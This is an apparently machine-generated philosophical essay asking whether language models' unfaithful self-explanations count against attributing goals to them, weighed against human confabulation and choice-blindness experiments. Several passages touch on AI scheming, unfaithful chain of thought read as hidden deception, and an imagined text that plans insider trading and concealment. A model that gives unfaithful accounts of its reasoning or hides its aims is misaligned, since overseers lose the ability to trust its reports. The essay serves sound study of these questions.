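# Confabulated reasons in people and unfaithful self-explanations in language models: do they count equally against having goals?

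## The argument to be judged and the terms it uses

People sometimes explain their actions with reasons that had nothing to do with why they acted, and psychologists have studied this since at least the 1970s. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give explanations of their answers that do not match what produced those answers. Some people take this to show that models have no goals. A common reply is that the same reasoning would show that humans have no goals either.

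*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti 2017) describes a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson published in 1977. Shoppers chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When the experimenters asked why, the shoppers talked about things like softness or colour and did not mention position.

The language-model case comes from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026). A user tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 secretly and to reply only DONE, and some turns later the model reports that its number was 7. If one replays the game with all randomness switched off until that last reply, the model is in exactly the same state every time but can still name different numbers. At most one of those numbers could match a number fixed earlier.

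### Terms

A self-explanation is what a person or model says about why it did something. Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own choice or its causes. The word has a clinical origin. Bortolotti describes a patient with frontal brain damage, married for thirty years, who says he has been married for four months and explains his four children by saying he adopted them. Philosophers disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Bortolotti prefers to require only that it be ill-grounded, because someone with no access to the relevant evidence may be right by luck. The narrower sense, which requires falsehood, is more useful for comparing people with models, because experiments that compare an account with a known cause can identify only the false ones.

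The two sides disagree partly about whether a model can be sincere, so "confabulation" is a loaded word for what models do. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) more cautiously describes a "structural analog" of confabulation. The more neutral term is "unfaithful explanation", which means a model's explanation that misstates what produced its output. An explanation that only leaves out a real cause is incomplete, but it need not say anything false. The shoppers' explanations had both faults, because they left out position and cited softness instead.

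Chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Both chain of thought and an explanation that a user requests afterwards can be unfaithful, but only chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model writes it first.

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting a system's behaviour by saying that it is trying to bring something about. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to trade honesty against confidentiality and finishing a task, makes a practical case for this. Inferring an agent's goal from the first half of its run lets one forecast the second half far better than one could without that hypothesis. The study makes no claim about mental states. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think there is little more to having a goal than behaving in ways that can be explained and predicted like this. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026),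 in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the view as holding that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, provided that its behaviour is complex enough for beliefs and desires to be the best explanation of it. They think the evidence on whether models meet this standard is inconclusive. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if a person wrote what a model writes, we would assume the person wanted to give a cooperative answer, and asks whether we should assume the same of the model.

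None of these accounts mentions what the system says about itself. That already makes trouble for the argument against model goals.

### The charge

Set out in steps, the argument against model goals runs as follows.

1. Language models' explanations often misstate the causes of their behaviour.
2. A system whose explanations often misstate the causes of its behaviour gives no ground for attributing goals to it.
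3. So language models give no ground for attributing goals to them.

Premise 1 is a matter for experiment. Premise 2 is the philosophical one, and it needs a name: call it the disqualification premise.

The argument has some force. When a dog goes for unattended food, we don't need the dog to explain why. A chatbot mostly produces text, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that in pure conversation language models have no strong distinction between acting and communicating. If talk is nearly all we get from a system, and its talk about itself is unreliable, we may seem to have no evidence left about its goals. But a system's talk about itself is only a small part of what it writes. A model that plays a game through text or repairs a program leaves a record that an observer can study without asking the model anything.

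The full charge seems to appear in print less often than its parts. *Coherent Without Grounding* comes close to premise 1 when it says that a model asked to explain something returns statistically probable text without access to the causes that the text is supposed to describe. That claim covers explanations of every kind, though, including self-explanations. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute come closer to the spirit of the charge. They examine research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and object that many of its findings do not justify talk of models' beliefs, preferences and goals. They also note that researchers often treat the chain of thought as showing what the model prefers, which others dispute. But they do not say that models lack goals, and they explicitly decline to call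 scheming impossible or even unlikely in future models.

Summerfield and colleagues also report the opposite inference. When a model's chain of thought omits something that evidently influenced the answer, some researchers interpret the omission as an attempt to deceive, which would require the model to have an aim worth hiding. The same kind of result can therefore be used to argue that models have no goals or that they have secret ones. This is a reason to doubt that unfaithfulness alone shows much about whether models have goals.

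Researchers who study unfaithful explanations often draw a narrower conclusion about interpretability, the attempt to find out how a model arrives at its outputs. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging the age of a text's author, then told them the right answer and asked them to explain their reasoning, in 603 sessions. The model that named its own bias most fluently was also the most strongly affected by it. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the experiment in which Johansson and colleagues got people to defend a choice of face that they had not made, and infers that a coherent explanation need not be an accurate one. Both conclusions are about what we can learn from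 an explanation, and one can accept them without taking a view on whether models have goals.

The larger conclusion matters for arguments about AI risk. Many people worry that powerful AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with humanity's, and Goldstein and Levinstein observe that much of this discussion simply assumes the systems will have goals. If the charge were sound, present models would not support that assumption.

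### The parity argument

The parity argument applies the disqualification premise to people.

1. People's explanations, too, often misstate the causes of their behaviour.
2. If the disqualification premise were true, people would therefore give no ground for attributing goals to them.
3. But people do give such ground.
4. So the disqualification premise is false.

Almost everyone would agree that we have grounds for attributing goals to people. A woman hurrying towards the station with a suitcase is probably trying to catch a train, and we can use that to predict much of what she will do in the next ten minutes, even if she would explain badly why she bought that suitcase. Psychologists also still use self-reports. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cites the classic work on their unreliability but still calls introspection a vital empirical tool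 in a variety of domains.

In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, Jessica Hullman describes and rejects a related argument that she sometimes hears. It holds that people cannot fully report their own reasoning, beliefs or intentions either, so demanding complete faithfulness from a model's reasoning text sets a higher bar for machines than for humans. She calls this bad logic, since we have no solid reason to think that similar processes produce the two kinds of report. The defence she describes is meant to protect the use of words such as "belief" and "desire" for machines. The parity argument can be less ambitious, because it has to establish only that one particular reason for refusing to speak of goals is a bad one.

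In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make the same demand for consistency of a different opponent, who says a model cannot have beliefs because it is "just" multiplying matrices or predicting the next word. Brains have a lower-level description too, so this opponent must either accept that the reasoning also debunks human minds or explain why it works only against models. The paper makes a similar point about errors. People commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, and nobody infers that people are incapable of judging such probabilities. Neither passage is about unfaithful self-explanations, so using this form of argument against the charge is an extension of the paper's argument, though a natural one.

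Someone who believes the charge can respond to the parity argument in three ways. One is to give up the disqualification premise. The charge then fails, and whether models have goals must be decided on whatever other evidence there is.

Another option is to keep the premise and conclude that we have no grounds for attributing goals to people either. This is consistent but very hard to accept. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that if his wanting something was not literally a cause of his reaching for it, then practically everything he believed was false.

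The remaining response is to find a relevant difference and rewrite the premise so that it applies to models but not to people. The simplest candidate is frequency. The word "often" is not tied to a number, so if people confabulated occasionally and models almost always, a threshold could be set between them. Other candidates are the kind of process behind the explanations and how much we know about people apart from what they tell us. The difference has to bear on goals, so one that only made models' self-explanations less trustworthy would not answer the charge.

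### No evidence of a goal, and no goal

The conclusion of the charge is that there is no *ground* for attributing goals to models. This is easily confused with the separate claim that models have no goals. If a witness to a burglary turns out to be unreliable, the jury loses its evidence that the defendant was in the house, but it has not learned that he was somewhere else.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a version of this rule for AI research. They hold that claims about a model's intent or inner mechanism need causal evidence, which comes from intervening on a suspected cause and ruling out alternatives. Without it, they say, researchers should downgrade the claim, for instance to a statement about how often a behaviour occurs. They list several possible causes of the same surface behaviour, including ambiguous instructions, role-play, a trained habit of finishing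 the task, and a genuine internal goal. A study that cannot distinguish between these causes has not ruled out a genuine goal, so downgrading the claim that a model has one does not mean denying it.

A little probability makes it clearer what the human experiments can contribute. Let G be the hypothesis that a system has goals, and U the finding that its self-explanations are often unfaithful. By Bayes' rule, U multiplies the odds on G by the ratio

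P(U | G) / P(U | not G).

So U counts against goals only if it is less likely in a system that has goals than in one that does not. The strongest reading of the charge assumes that a system with goals would hardly ever misexplain itself. People are a counterexample if they confabulate often enough. But experiments on people don't measure how often a system without goals would misexplain itself. If a goalless generator of plausible text would do so nearly always, then unfaithful explanations remain some evidence against goals even if the parity argument succeeds, though they fall well short of ruling goals out.

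Even if the parity argument succeeds, it does not show that models have goals. Shkolnikov imagines a device that tosses two coins to complete a statement: "I will (or will not) trade on insider information. I will (or will not) admit this to the user." A quarter of the time, the result reads like a plan to cheat and conceal it. The device has no goals, and we know this from how it works, not from the quality of its reports. Yet the parity argument applies equally to the device and to a language model, because bad self-reports do not by themselves rule out goals in either, so the argument cannot establish that anything has a goal.

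Human confabulation, however common, does not make a model's self-explanations evidence of its goals. If a model would write "I want to help" whether or not it wanted anything, that sentence is not evidence of what it wants.

### Errors about choices, reasons and goals

"Misstating the causes of one's behaviour" covers several mistakes, and experiments usually test only one of them. A choice error is being wrong about what one chose, a reason error is being wrong about why one chose it, and a goal error is being wrong about what one is trying to achieve.

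The shoppers made a reason error. They knew which pair of stockings they had picked, and nothing in the study suggests that they were mistaken about their goal, which was to pick a good pair. Bortolotti says more generally that people who confabulate in this way know what they chose and lack only key information about how they came to choose it. The model that reports a secret number of 7 makes a choice error, since it reports a selection that had not taken place. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also tests for choice errors by letting a model pick the better of two responses, telling it that it preferred the other one, and checking whether it goes along with this. A man makes a goal error if he believes that he is arguing to get at the truth when he is arguing to win, though he may know exactly which claims he chose to defend.

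A result about one of these errors need not apply to the others. Someone who defends a face she did not pick has lost track of her choice, but she may have wanted to pick the more attractive face, and may still want to. Similarly, a model that fails to mention what decided its answer may still have been trying to answer correctly. The errors can coincide, because people sometimes give an aim as their reason. If someone says "I took it to save money" but saving money played no part in the choice, she is wrong about both her reason and her goal. But when the false reason is softness or colour, the experiment has tested what people know about the influences on their choice, and does not establish what their aims were.

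Even a goal error would not be enough to establish the charge, because someone can be wrong about what they are trying to achieve only if they are trying to achieve something. If a model's statement of its goal is false, the model may have a different goal or no goal, and we need evidence other than the statement to tell which.

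## Testing people: swapping a choice and asking for reasons

The stocking study showed that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not that it swayed any particular shopper, because some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. In 2005 four researchers, three of them at Lund University, published a method that can detect confabulation in individuals. A participant chooses between two things, the experimenter secretly hands over the rejected one, and the participant explains why they chose it. A trial with a secret swap is called a manipulated trial. Choice blindness means accepting the rejected option as one's own choice, usually while giving reasons for it.

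### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, recruited 120 people for what they described as a study of choice and facial attractiveness. Each person saw 15 pairs of greyscale photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face. On six trials the experimenter also asked why they had chosen that face. Three of those six trials were manipulated, always the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs.

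The experimenter swapped the photographs with a card trick, having hidden a second card showing the other face behind each one. When the participant pointed to a photograph, the experimenter flipped both pictures down onto the table and slid the hidden card across, covering the original with his sleeve. About two seconds later, the participant picked up a picture of the woman they had just rejected and began explaining why they had chosen her.

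Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and the rest could take as long as they liked. The experimenters also varied how much the swapped faces resembled each other. Independent raters gave one set of pairs an average similarity of 5.7 out of 10 and the other set 3.4.

A swap counted as concurrently detected if the participant showed any sign of noticing when it happened, even just by remarking that something had gone wrong with the choice. Afterwards, the experimenters interviewed participants, starting with "What did you think about the experiment?", moving to more pointed questions, and ending with a full explanation of the trick. Participants who then said they had noticed something like this looked through their pictures and picked out the suspicious ones. Correct picks counted as retrospective detection, with a separate category for people who also picked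 pictures that had not been swapped.

The experimenters dropped two participants who had seen through a badly performed trick, which left 354 manipulated trials. Participants detected 46 of these swaps (13%) at the time, and counting every kind of later detection brought the total to no more than 26%. They detected somewhat more with unlimited viewing time, but it made no difference whether they had two or five seconds, or how similar the faces were. If anything, these figures overstate detection, because someone who catches one swap starts watching for the next. When the experimenters discarded all trials after a participant's first detection, the rate fell significantly.

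Surprisingly, people justified choices they had not made in much the same way as choices they had made. Three raters who did not know which explanations came from manipulated trials found no difference in how often people could give no reason, how much they laughed, or whether they used the past or present tense. Emotion, detail and confidence were also about the same. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often on manipulated trials, though in only 5% of those explanations.

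This similarity may be partly due to how short the explanations were. They averaged 33 characters on ordinary trials and 38 on manipulated ones. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) re-examined a collection of such explanations computationally, by counting words and comparing meanings statistically, and again found very few differences.

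Some of the reasons participants gave matched only one of the two faces. Johansson and colleagues quote a participant who said "because she had dark hair" after choosing the blonde, so dark hair cannot have been the reason for the choice. Other reasons fitted the original choice but not the picture in hand, as when someone said "because she smiled" about a woman who looked solemn. That participant had apparently remembered a real reason but lost track of the face it belonged to. Many explanations, such as those about a nose or a personality, fitted either face, so the experiment cannot show whether they were invented.

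Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of these results without committing to it. If invented explanations look just like ordinary ones, perhaps the ordinary ones are mostly invented too, and we need a special argument to show that people report their reasons truthfully. But the resemblance would also arise if people normally report their reasons quite well and can imitate such a report when they have nothing to go on.

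### Jam, morals and politics

Few people have worked-out views on attractiveness, so later experiments used choices that people know or care more about. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stall in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The experimenters then switched the contents by turning over double-ended jars, a method explained in the review *Magic on the Menu*. Shoppers sampled what they thought was their choice again while explaining why they preferred it. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

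A supermarket swap can succeed because shoppers may not mind which jam they get, but it is harder to be indifferent about whether the government may read people's e-mail. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. Roughly half rated abstract principles, and the rest rated concrete issues from the Swedish news. The survey was on a clipboard, and when participants folded the first page over, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off a slip of paper, revealing altered versions of some statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now saw their handwritten rating beside a statement that it should be permitted.

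The experimenter then asked participants to read out and defend three answers, two of which the slip had reversed. Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversed answers, saying things like "I must have misread", and virtually nobody suspected a trick. When they did not correct a reversed answer, they often defended the opposite of their view at some length. Raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers agreed unanimously that 53% of the participants had argued against their own position at least once.

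Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried something similar before the 2010 Swedish general election. While a participant filled in a survey on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, the experimenter secretly filled in a second copy favouring the other side, then stuck it over the original. The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of the 113 people in the manipulated group and asked them to justify about four of these. They corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 47% of them corrected none. All but one attributed any mistakes to themselves, saying they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of the group accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

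The financial version was less dramatic because each swap changed only part of a choice. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, had people assemble imaginary pension portfolios from a list of funds, then replaced one of the funds they had chosen. Participants detected between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps, depending on how one treats people who left after detecting the first. When people missed the swap, 62% of their explanations still followed their original preferences and only 20% implied a substantial change. This suggests that people can overlook a wrong item in a portfolio and still describe correctly what they wanted from it.

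### How often people report a swap

Other laboratories have varied the materials and the questions. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces, then showed them some ratings altered by three points. Participants caught 107 of the 264 altered ratings (40.5%). The paper's abstract gives 40.5% as the share they missed, which doesn't match the counts. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, swapped pictures of classroom chairs in tests of pupils aged 11 to 16, and toys in tests of children aged 7 to 10.

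Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) repeated the face experiment in China on a computer, using neutral, sad and happy faces (*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*). Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) also ran theirs on a computer, using colour photographs in one experiment and faces in another (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*). The table gives the share of swaps that people detected in each study.

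| Study | What the experimenters swapped | Detected at the time | Including detection when asked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces, by card trick | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Jam and tea | – | At most a third |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Hall and colleagues | Current moral issues | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Hall and colleagues | Political answers | 22% | – |
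| McLaughlin and Somerville | One fund in a pension portfolio | – | 28.5% to 37.2% |
| Sagana and colleagues | Ratings of faces | 40.5% | – |
| Sauerland and colleagues | Classroom chairs (ages 11 to 16) | 9.5% to 11.1% | 54.8% to 57.8% |
| Sauerland and colleagues | Toys (ages 7 to 10) | 50.9% to 62.9% | 52.7% to 72.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Neutral faces, on screen | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Sad faces, on screen | 15.6% | 17.8% |
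| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs, on screen | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces, on screen | 59.8% | 71.7% |

The famous 13% is near the bottom of this range. The rate of choice blindness in people varies between experiments, so anyone comparing people with language models has to say which human experiment they mean.

Similarity between the options explains only part of the variation in how often people notice swaps. It made no difference among Johansson and colleagues' participants or the adolescents. With pensions, however, people caught 24.5% of the swaps between similar funds and at least 33.8% of those between dissimilar ones. Grassi and colleagues' participants reported fewer swaps when the faces were equally attractive, but the study found no such effect for equally beautiful photographs.

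Raising the stakes has mostly failed to help people detect the swaps. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that trying to motivate the jam and tea tasters did not change their detection rate. Sauerland and colleagues told some pupils that their headmaster would use their answers to decide which furniture to buy, but those pupils did no better than the rest. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants better odds in a prize draw, also without effect. How strongly people already felt seems to matter more. In the moral survey, the more firmly someone had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct its reversal. But even when people had marked the very end of the scale, they failed to correct 31.4% of the reversals. Grassi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Somerville and McGowan (2016), *Can chocolate cure blindness?*,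 in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85% of the swaps.

Forgetting could also explain why people accept altered ratings. After their participants had defended the altered ratings, Sagana and colleagues told them that some had been changed and asked for the original ones. Participants gave the exact original rating for 46.2% of the faces whose ratings had been altered and 45.8% of the others. They repeated the altered rating only 2.7% of the time, though their answers drifted slightly towards it. Their recall was not significantly better for the alterations they had noticed than for those they had missed. Many participants therefore seem to have accepted a wrong rating while they could still recall the right one. However, as Sagana and colleagues acknowledge, participants may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings.

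How many people report detecting a swap depends heavily on how experimenters ask. Only about one adolescent in ten wrote anything about the swapped chair at the time. In a questionnaire afterwards, the experimenters told them, falsely, that only some pupils' choices had been manipulated, and asked whether they thought theirs had been and which pictures were affected. This time more than half correctly identified the chair. Blind guessing would not often pick the right pair out of five, so most of these pupils either had noticed the swap earlier or could work it out once it was suggested.

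Johansson and colleagues knew that their detection figures depended on how they questioned participants. If they had ended the interview after asking whether anything had seemed odd, they would have recorded just one retrospective detection. They also expected that they would have found more detections by asking "was this your choice?" on every trial, and that most people would have spotted the swaps at once if told to look for them. They defended their method by saying that nobody asks us such questions after each decision in ordinary life, and that they wanted to know how closely people monitor their choices when they have no reason to be suspicious. That is a fair defence for a study of everyday vigilance, but it is less helpful for working out whether participants who didn't report a swap believed the reasons they gave.

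### Noticing without saying so

Suppose a participant notices that the face is wrong, thinks "that's odd", and carries on without mentioning it. The experimenter records choice blindness, even though the participant noticed the change. Grassi and colleagues credit Moore and Haggard with raising this possibility, called covert detection, in 2006, a year after the face experiment. The usual interpretation of choice blindness holds only if covert detection is rare.

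Grassi and colleagues set out to measure it with 64 participants, who each completed 30 trials, eight of them manipulated. In the first experiment, 41 people chose which of two colour photographs they thought had scored higher in a competition. In the second, 23 people chose the more attractive of two faces. After each choice they would have to explain, participants saw a single picture for five seconds before speaking, and a camera measured the size of one pupil, because pupils widen when people are surprised. Participants had time to look at the wrong picture, and because there was no card trick, they saw no physical demonstration that it must be the one they had picked.

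At the end, the experimenters asked participants whether they had noticed anything special. Then they revealed the swaps, asked those who had kept quiet why, and had everyone mark the manipulated pairs on a sheet showing all of them.

With photographs, participants reported 185 of 328 swaps at the time. Leaving aside a few ambiguous remarks, they correctly marked 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported on the sheet afterwards. They rarely marked a pair that had not been swapped. The ten people who had reported nothing during the experiment identified the swaps as well as everyone else.

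Participants gave ordinary reasons for keeping quiet about swaps they had noticed. Nine of the ten who never reported a swap said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Of the 13 who had reported some swaps but not others, 11 said they had thought they pressed the wrong key, and seven had suspected a fault in the experiment. Others seem not to have cared much, and one called the choice "a 50:50 decision". One participant said "Huh? I did not choose that" when the first wrong pictures appeared, and then gave reasons for having chosen them.

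The pupil measurements support the same conclusion. Pupils widened more on manipulated trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the participant reported the swap. The researchers could tell manipulated trials from ordinary ones by pupil size alone 65.5% of the time with photographs and 60.8% with faces, but they could not tell reported swaps from unreported ones at all.

Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues count 135 of 206 unreported swaps, or 65.5%, as covert detections. They call their evidence conclusive and say it casts doubt on the general validity of choice blindness. The first experiment gives strong evidence that many silent participants had noticed. But most of those detections come from photographs. With faces, which the original study used, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported.

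Even that low figure is hard to interpret. Participants in the face experiment later picked out only 52.7% of the swaps they had reported at the time. They had forgotten the rest, so failing to mark a pair on the sheet is poor evidence that someone missed the swap. The original study has the same weakness, because it also used unfamiliar black-and-white faces and asked people to pick out the manipulated ones afterwards.

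The sheet may instead overcount the swaps people noticed. Someone who missed a swap might still remember preferring the other picture and, once told about the trick, infer that the pictures had been swapped. Sagana and colleagues' results make this plausible, since their participants could often give the original rating for an alteration they had not caught. Grassi and colleagues admit that such inference may have inflated their count. But it cannot explain all the reports, because in the photograph experiment 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures in reply to the open question, before anyone had told them about the swaps.

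The most important pupil comparisons rest on very few observations. They concern trials on which people neither reported the swap nor identified it later, where pupil widening would suggest that they had not truly missed it. In the photograph experiment, only 11 participants contributed usable trials of this type, 16 in total, and the widening was not statistically significant, though it was for faces. The failure to find a difference between reported and unreported swaps is also weak evidence that none exists, since a real difference would often go undetected in groups this small.

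A wider pupil does not show what the person was aware of. Grassi and colleagues discuss an earlier eye-tracking study by the Lund group, *Looking at choice blindness* (Pärnamets and colleagues, 2023), which also found wider pupils on swaps that participants had not reported. Pärnamets and colleagues took this as a possible sign of greater mental effort in people who remained unaware of the swap. Unlike Grassi and colleagues, they found that pupils widened still more when people did report it. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik and colleagues, 2017) found that people were less confident about altered political answers even when they did not detect the alteration, and similarly interprets this as unconscious detection. Grassi and colleagues reply that their own participants said they had noticed the swaps and could usually show which photographs had changed.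 This is persuasive evidence that those participants were aware of the swaps, but it does not settle whether the Lund participants were.

The Lund group had argued against covert detection well before this. In the paper on moral attitudes, Hall and colleagues argue that correcting an answer was easy, because everybody has ticked the wrong box before. They had told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. The last interview question also let anyone embarrassed at having argued for the wrong side save face by claiming to have noticed. Participants who had not reported a swap were usually surprised and curious when they learned of it, and it would be odd for so many people to fake that reaction. In the face experiment, 84% of those who had noticed nothing believed that they would have caught such a trick if someone had tried it on them.

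## Testing people: comparing stated reasons with known causes

Swapping a photograph shows whether people notice that they have been handed the wrong one, but it often doesn't show whether the reasons they give are false. In an older method, experimenters vary one feature of a situation, check whether this changes what people do, and then ask them why they did it. If the feature made a difference and nobody mentions it, the explanations omit a known cause.

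In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments of this kind and added several of their own, including the stocking study. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

### Stockings and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by accident, while trying and failing to influence people's opinions of clothes by changing how the clothes smelled. They ran two studies, one in which 378 passers-by judged four different nightgowns and one in which 52 judged the stockings. Interviewers asked which item was the best quality and then why. People chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Virtually everyone denied that position could have had an effect when asked directly, and many glanced worriedly at the interviewer, as if they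 thought they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a lunatic.

In another experiment, 81 psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. "Ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to bring to mind Tide, an American detergent. Nisbett and Wilson used eight such cues, and all of them made the expected answers more frequent, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

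When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students had noticed any influence. For each expected answer, they estimated how many students the pairs had influenced by taking the number who gave that answer and subtracting the number who would have given it anyway. The number who claimed to have been influenced ranged from 0% to 244% of this estimate, depending on the answer.

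As with the stockings, the group figures do not show that any one student confabulated. About half of the cued students who gave an expected answer would probably have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation. It may have been partly right for the others too, since "ocean" would hardly bring Tide to mind for someone who had never heard of it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the causes they studied were often necessary but not sufficient, and that people may often have been right to say something else mattered more.

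The parity argument requires that people often misexplain themselves, but these experiments can't show how often that happens in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add, however, that they turned out to be no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect.

### Explanations from shared beliefs

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who can't observe the causes of their behaviour explain it by judging which causes would be plausible, using beliefs about behaviour that they mostly share with those around them. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there, though he might well be right. On this theory, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is easy to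 notice and seems likely, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit him. They are likely to miss a cause that is hard to notice and seems implausible, such as the position of stockings on a table.

If participants rely on shared beliefs, as the theory claims, people who were never in the experiment should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Wilson report a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows in which women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file mentioned that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, said how such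 facts would influence them.

The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Participants described very accurately what influenced their judgements of intelligence, but observers did just as well, with a correlation of .98 between their predictions and the actual effects. On the other three judgements, participants and observers were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that a correct report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess could be.

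This theory makes people seem more like language models than choice blindness does. If people produce plausible reasons without consulting the causes of their judgements, they are doing something like what *Coherent Without Grounding* describes in models. That would partly answer Hullman's objection to such comparisons.

But Nisbett and Wilson, in the most famous critique of self-explanation, mostly do not dispute that people know their own aims. They allow that people know what they are attending to and feeling, and that they know their own plans and evaluations better than observers do. They also say that a person may know whether he was pursuing a particular intention when an observer does not. This knowledge has limits, since their review includes experiments in which people's behaviour suggested a change in motivation that they failed to report.

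### Averages and individuals

The correlations in the table compare group averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made one participant like the applicant more and had no effect on another, and each reported this correctly. Comparing group averages would not show that either participant was right.

Smith and Miller made this objection in a 1978 reply and reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data. They compared each participant's ratings with her own reports, as MacCoun (1983) explains in *In Search of Introspection*. Participants who called a factor influential tended to give above-average ratings, and the correlations were small but statistically significant. Smith and Miller considered this clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes. The averages had hidden these correlations, but the correlations could arise without direct access to the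 process. A participant who remembered giving a high rating could have inferred that a favourable fact must have helped.

Critics also thought the experimenters were asking participants for something they couldn't know. Each participant read only one version of the file, so to tell how much the coffee mattered, she would have had to know how she would have rated the same applicant without it. The experimenters themselves could find this out only by comparing groups. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, ironically recommends this type of design as ideal for anyone who wants to prove that people lack insight into themselves.

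MacCoun quotes a reply from Nisbett and his colleague Lee Ross that "life itself has a between design". We meet a warm instructor or a cold one, but never two who differ only in warmth. This is a good defence of the experiments as a guide to everyday explanations, which people also have to give without a comparison. But it partly changes the account of why people get their reasons wrong. They may have seen too little of their own behaviour to work out its causes, rather than having no access to their minds.

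Some studies find that people who judge many cases can report quite accurately how much weight they gave to different considerations, but repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy. MacCoun describes a study by Weiss and Brown in which women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. Their beliefs about what had influenced their mood differed greatly from the influences the researchers estimated statistically, and observers gave almost the same answers as the women.

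Smith and Miller's objection therefore weakens the claim that people know nothing about what influences them. But the stocking result still holds, because position affected the group's choices and no one mentioned it.

### What the observer comparison can show

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson's position was unfalsifiable, because it counts an inaccurate report as a failure of introspection and an accurate one as a lucky application of a shared belief. The comparison with observers was supposed to solve this problem, since a participant with real insight should do better than an outsider. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (Adair and Spinner, 1981) replies that agreement between participants and observers is a confounded test of access. Two people can agree that it is raining because one has looked out of the window and the other has read the forecast. Similarly,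 participants could have introspected correctly about their judgements of intelligence while observers guessed correctly.

This objection is weaker for the judgements of liking, sympathy and flexibility, where participants and observers made the same mistakes. We would not expect this if participants had remembered accurately and observers had guessed. These shared errors are the study's best evidence for the theory of plausible causes, although each correlation seems to be based on just five pairs of averages, one for each factor.

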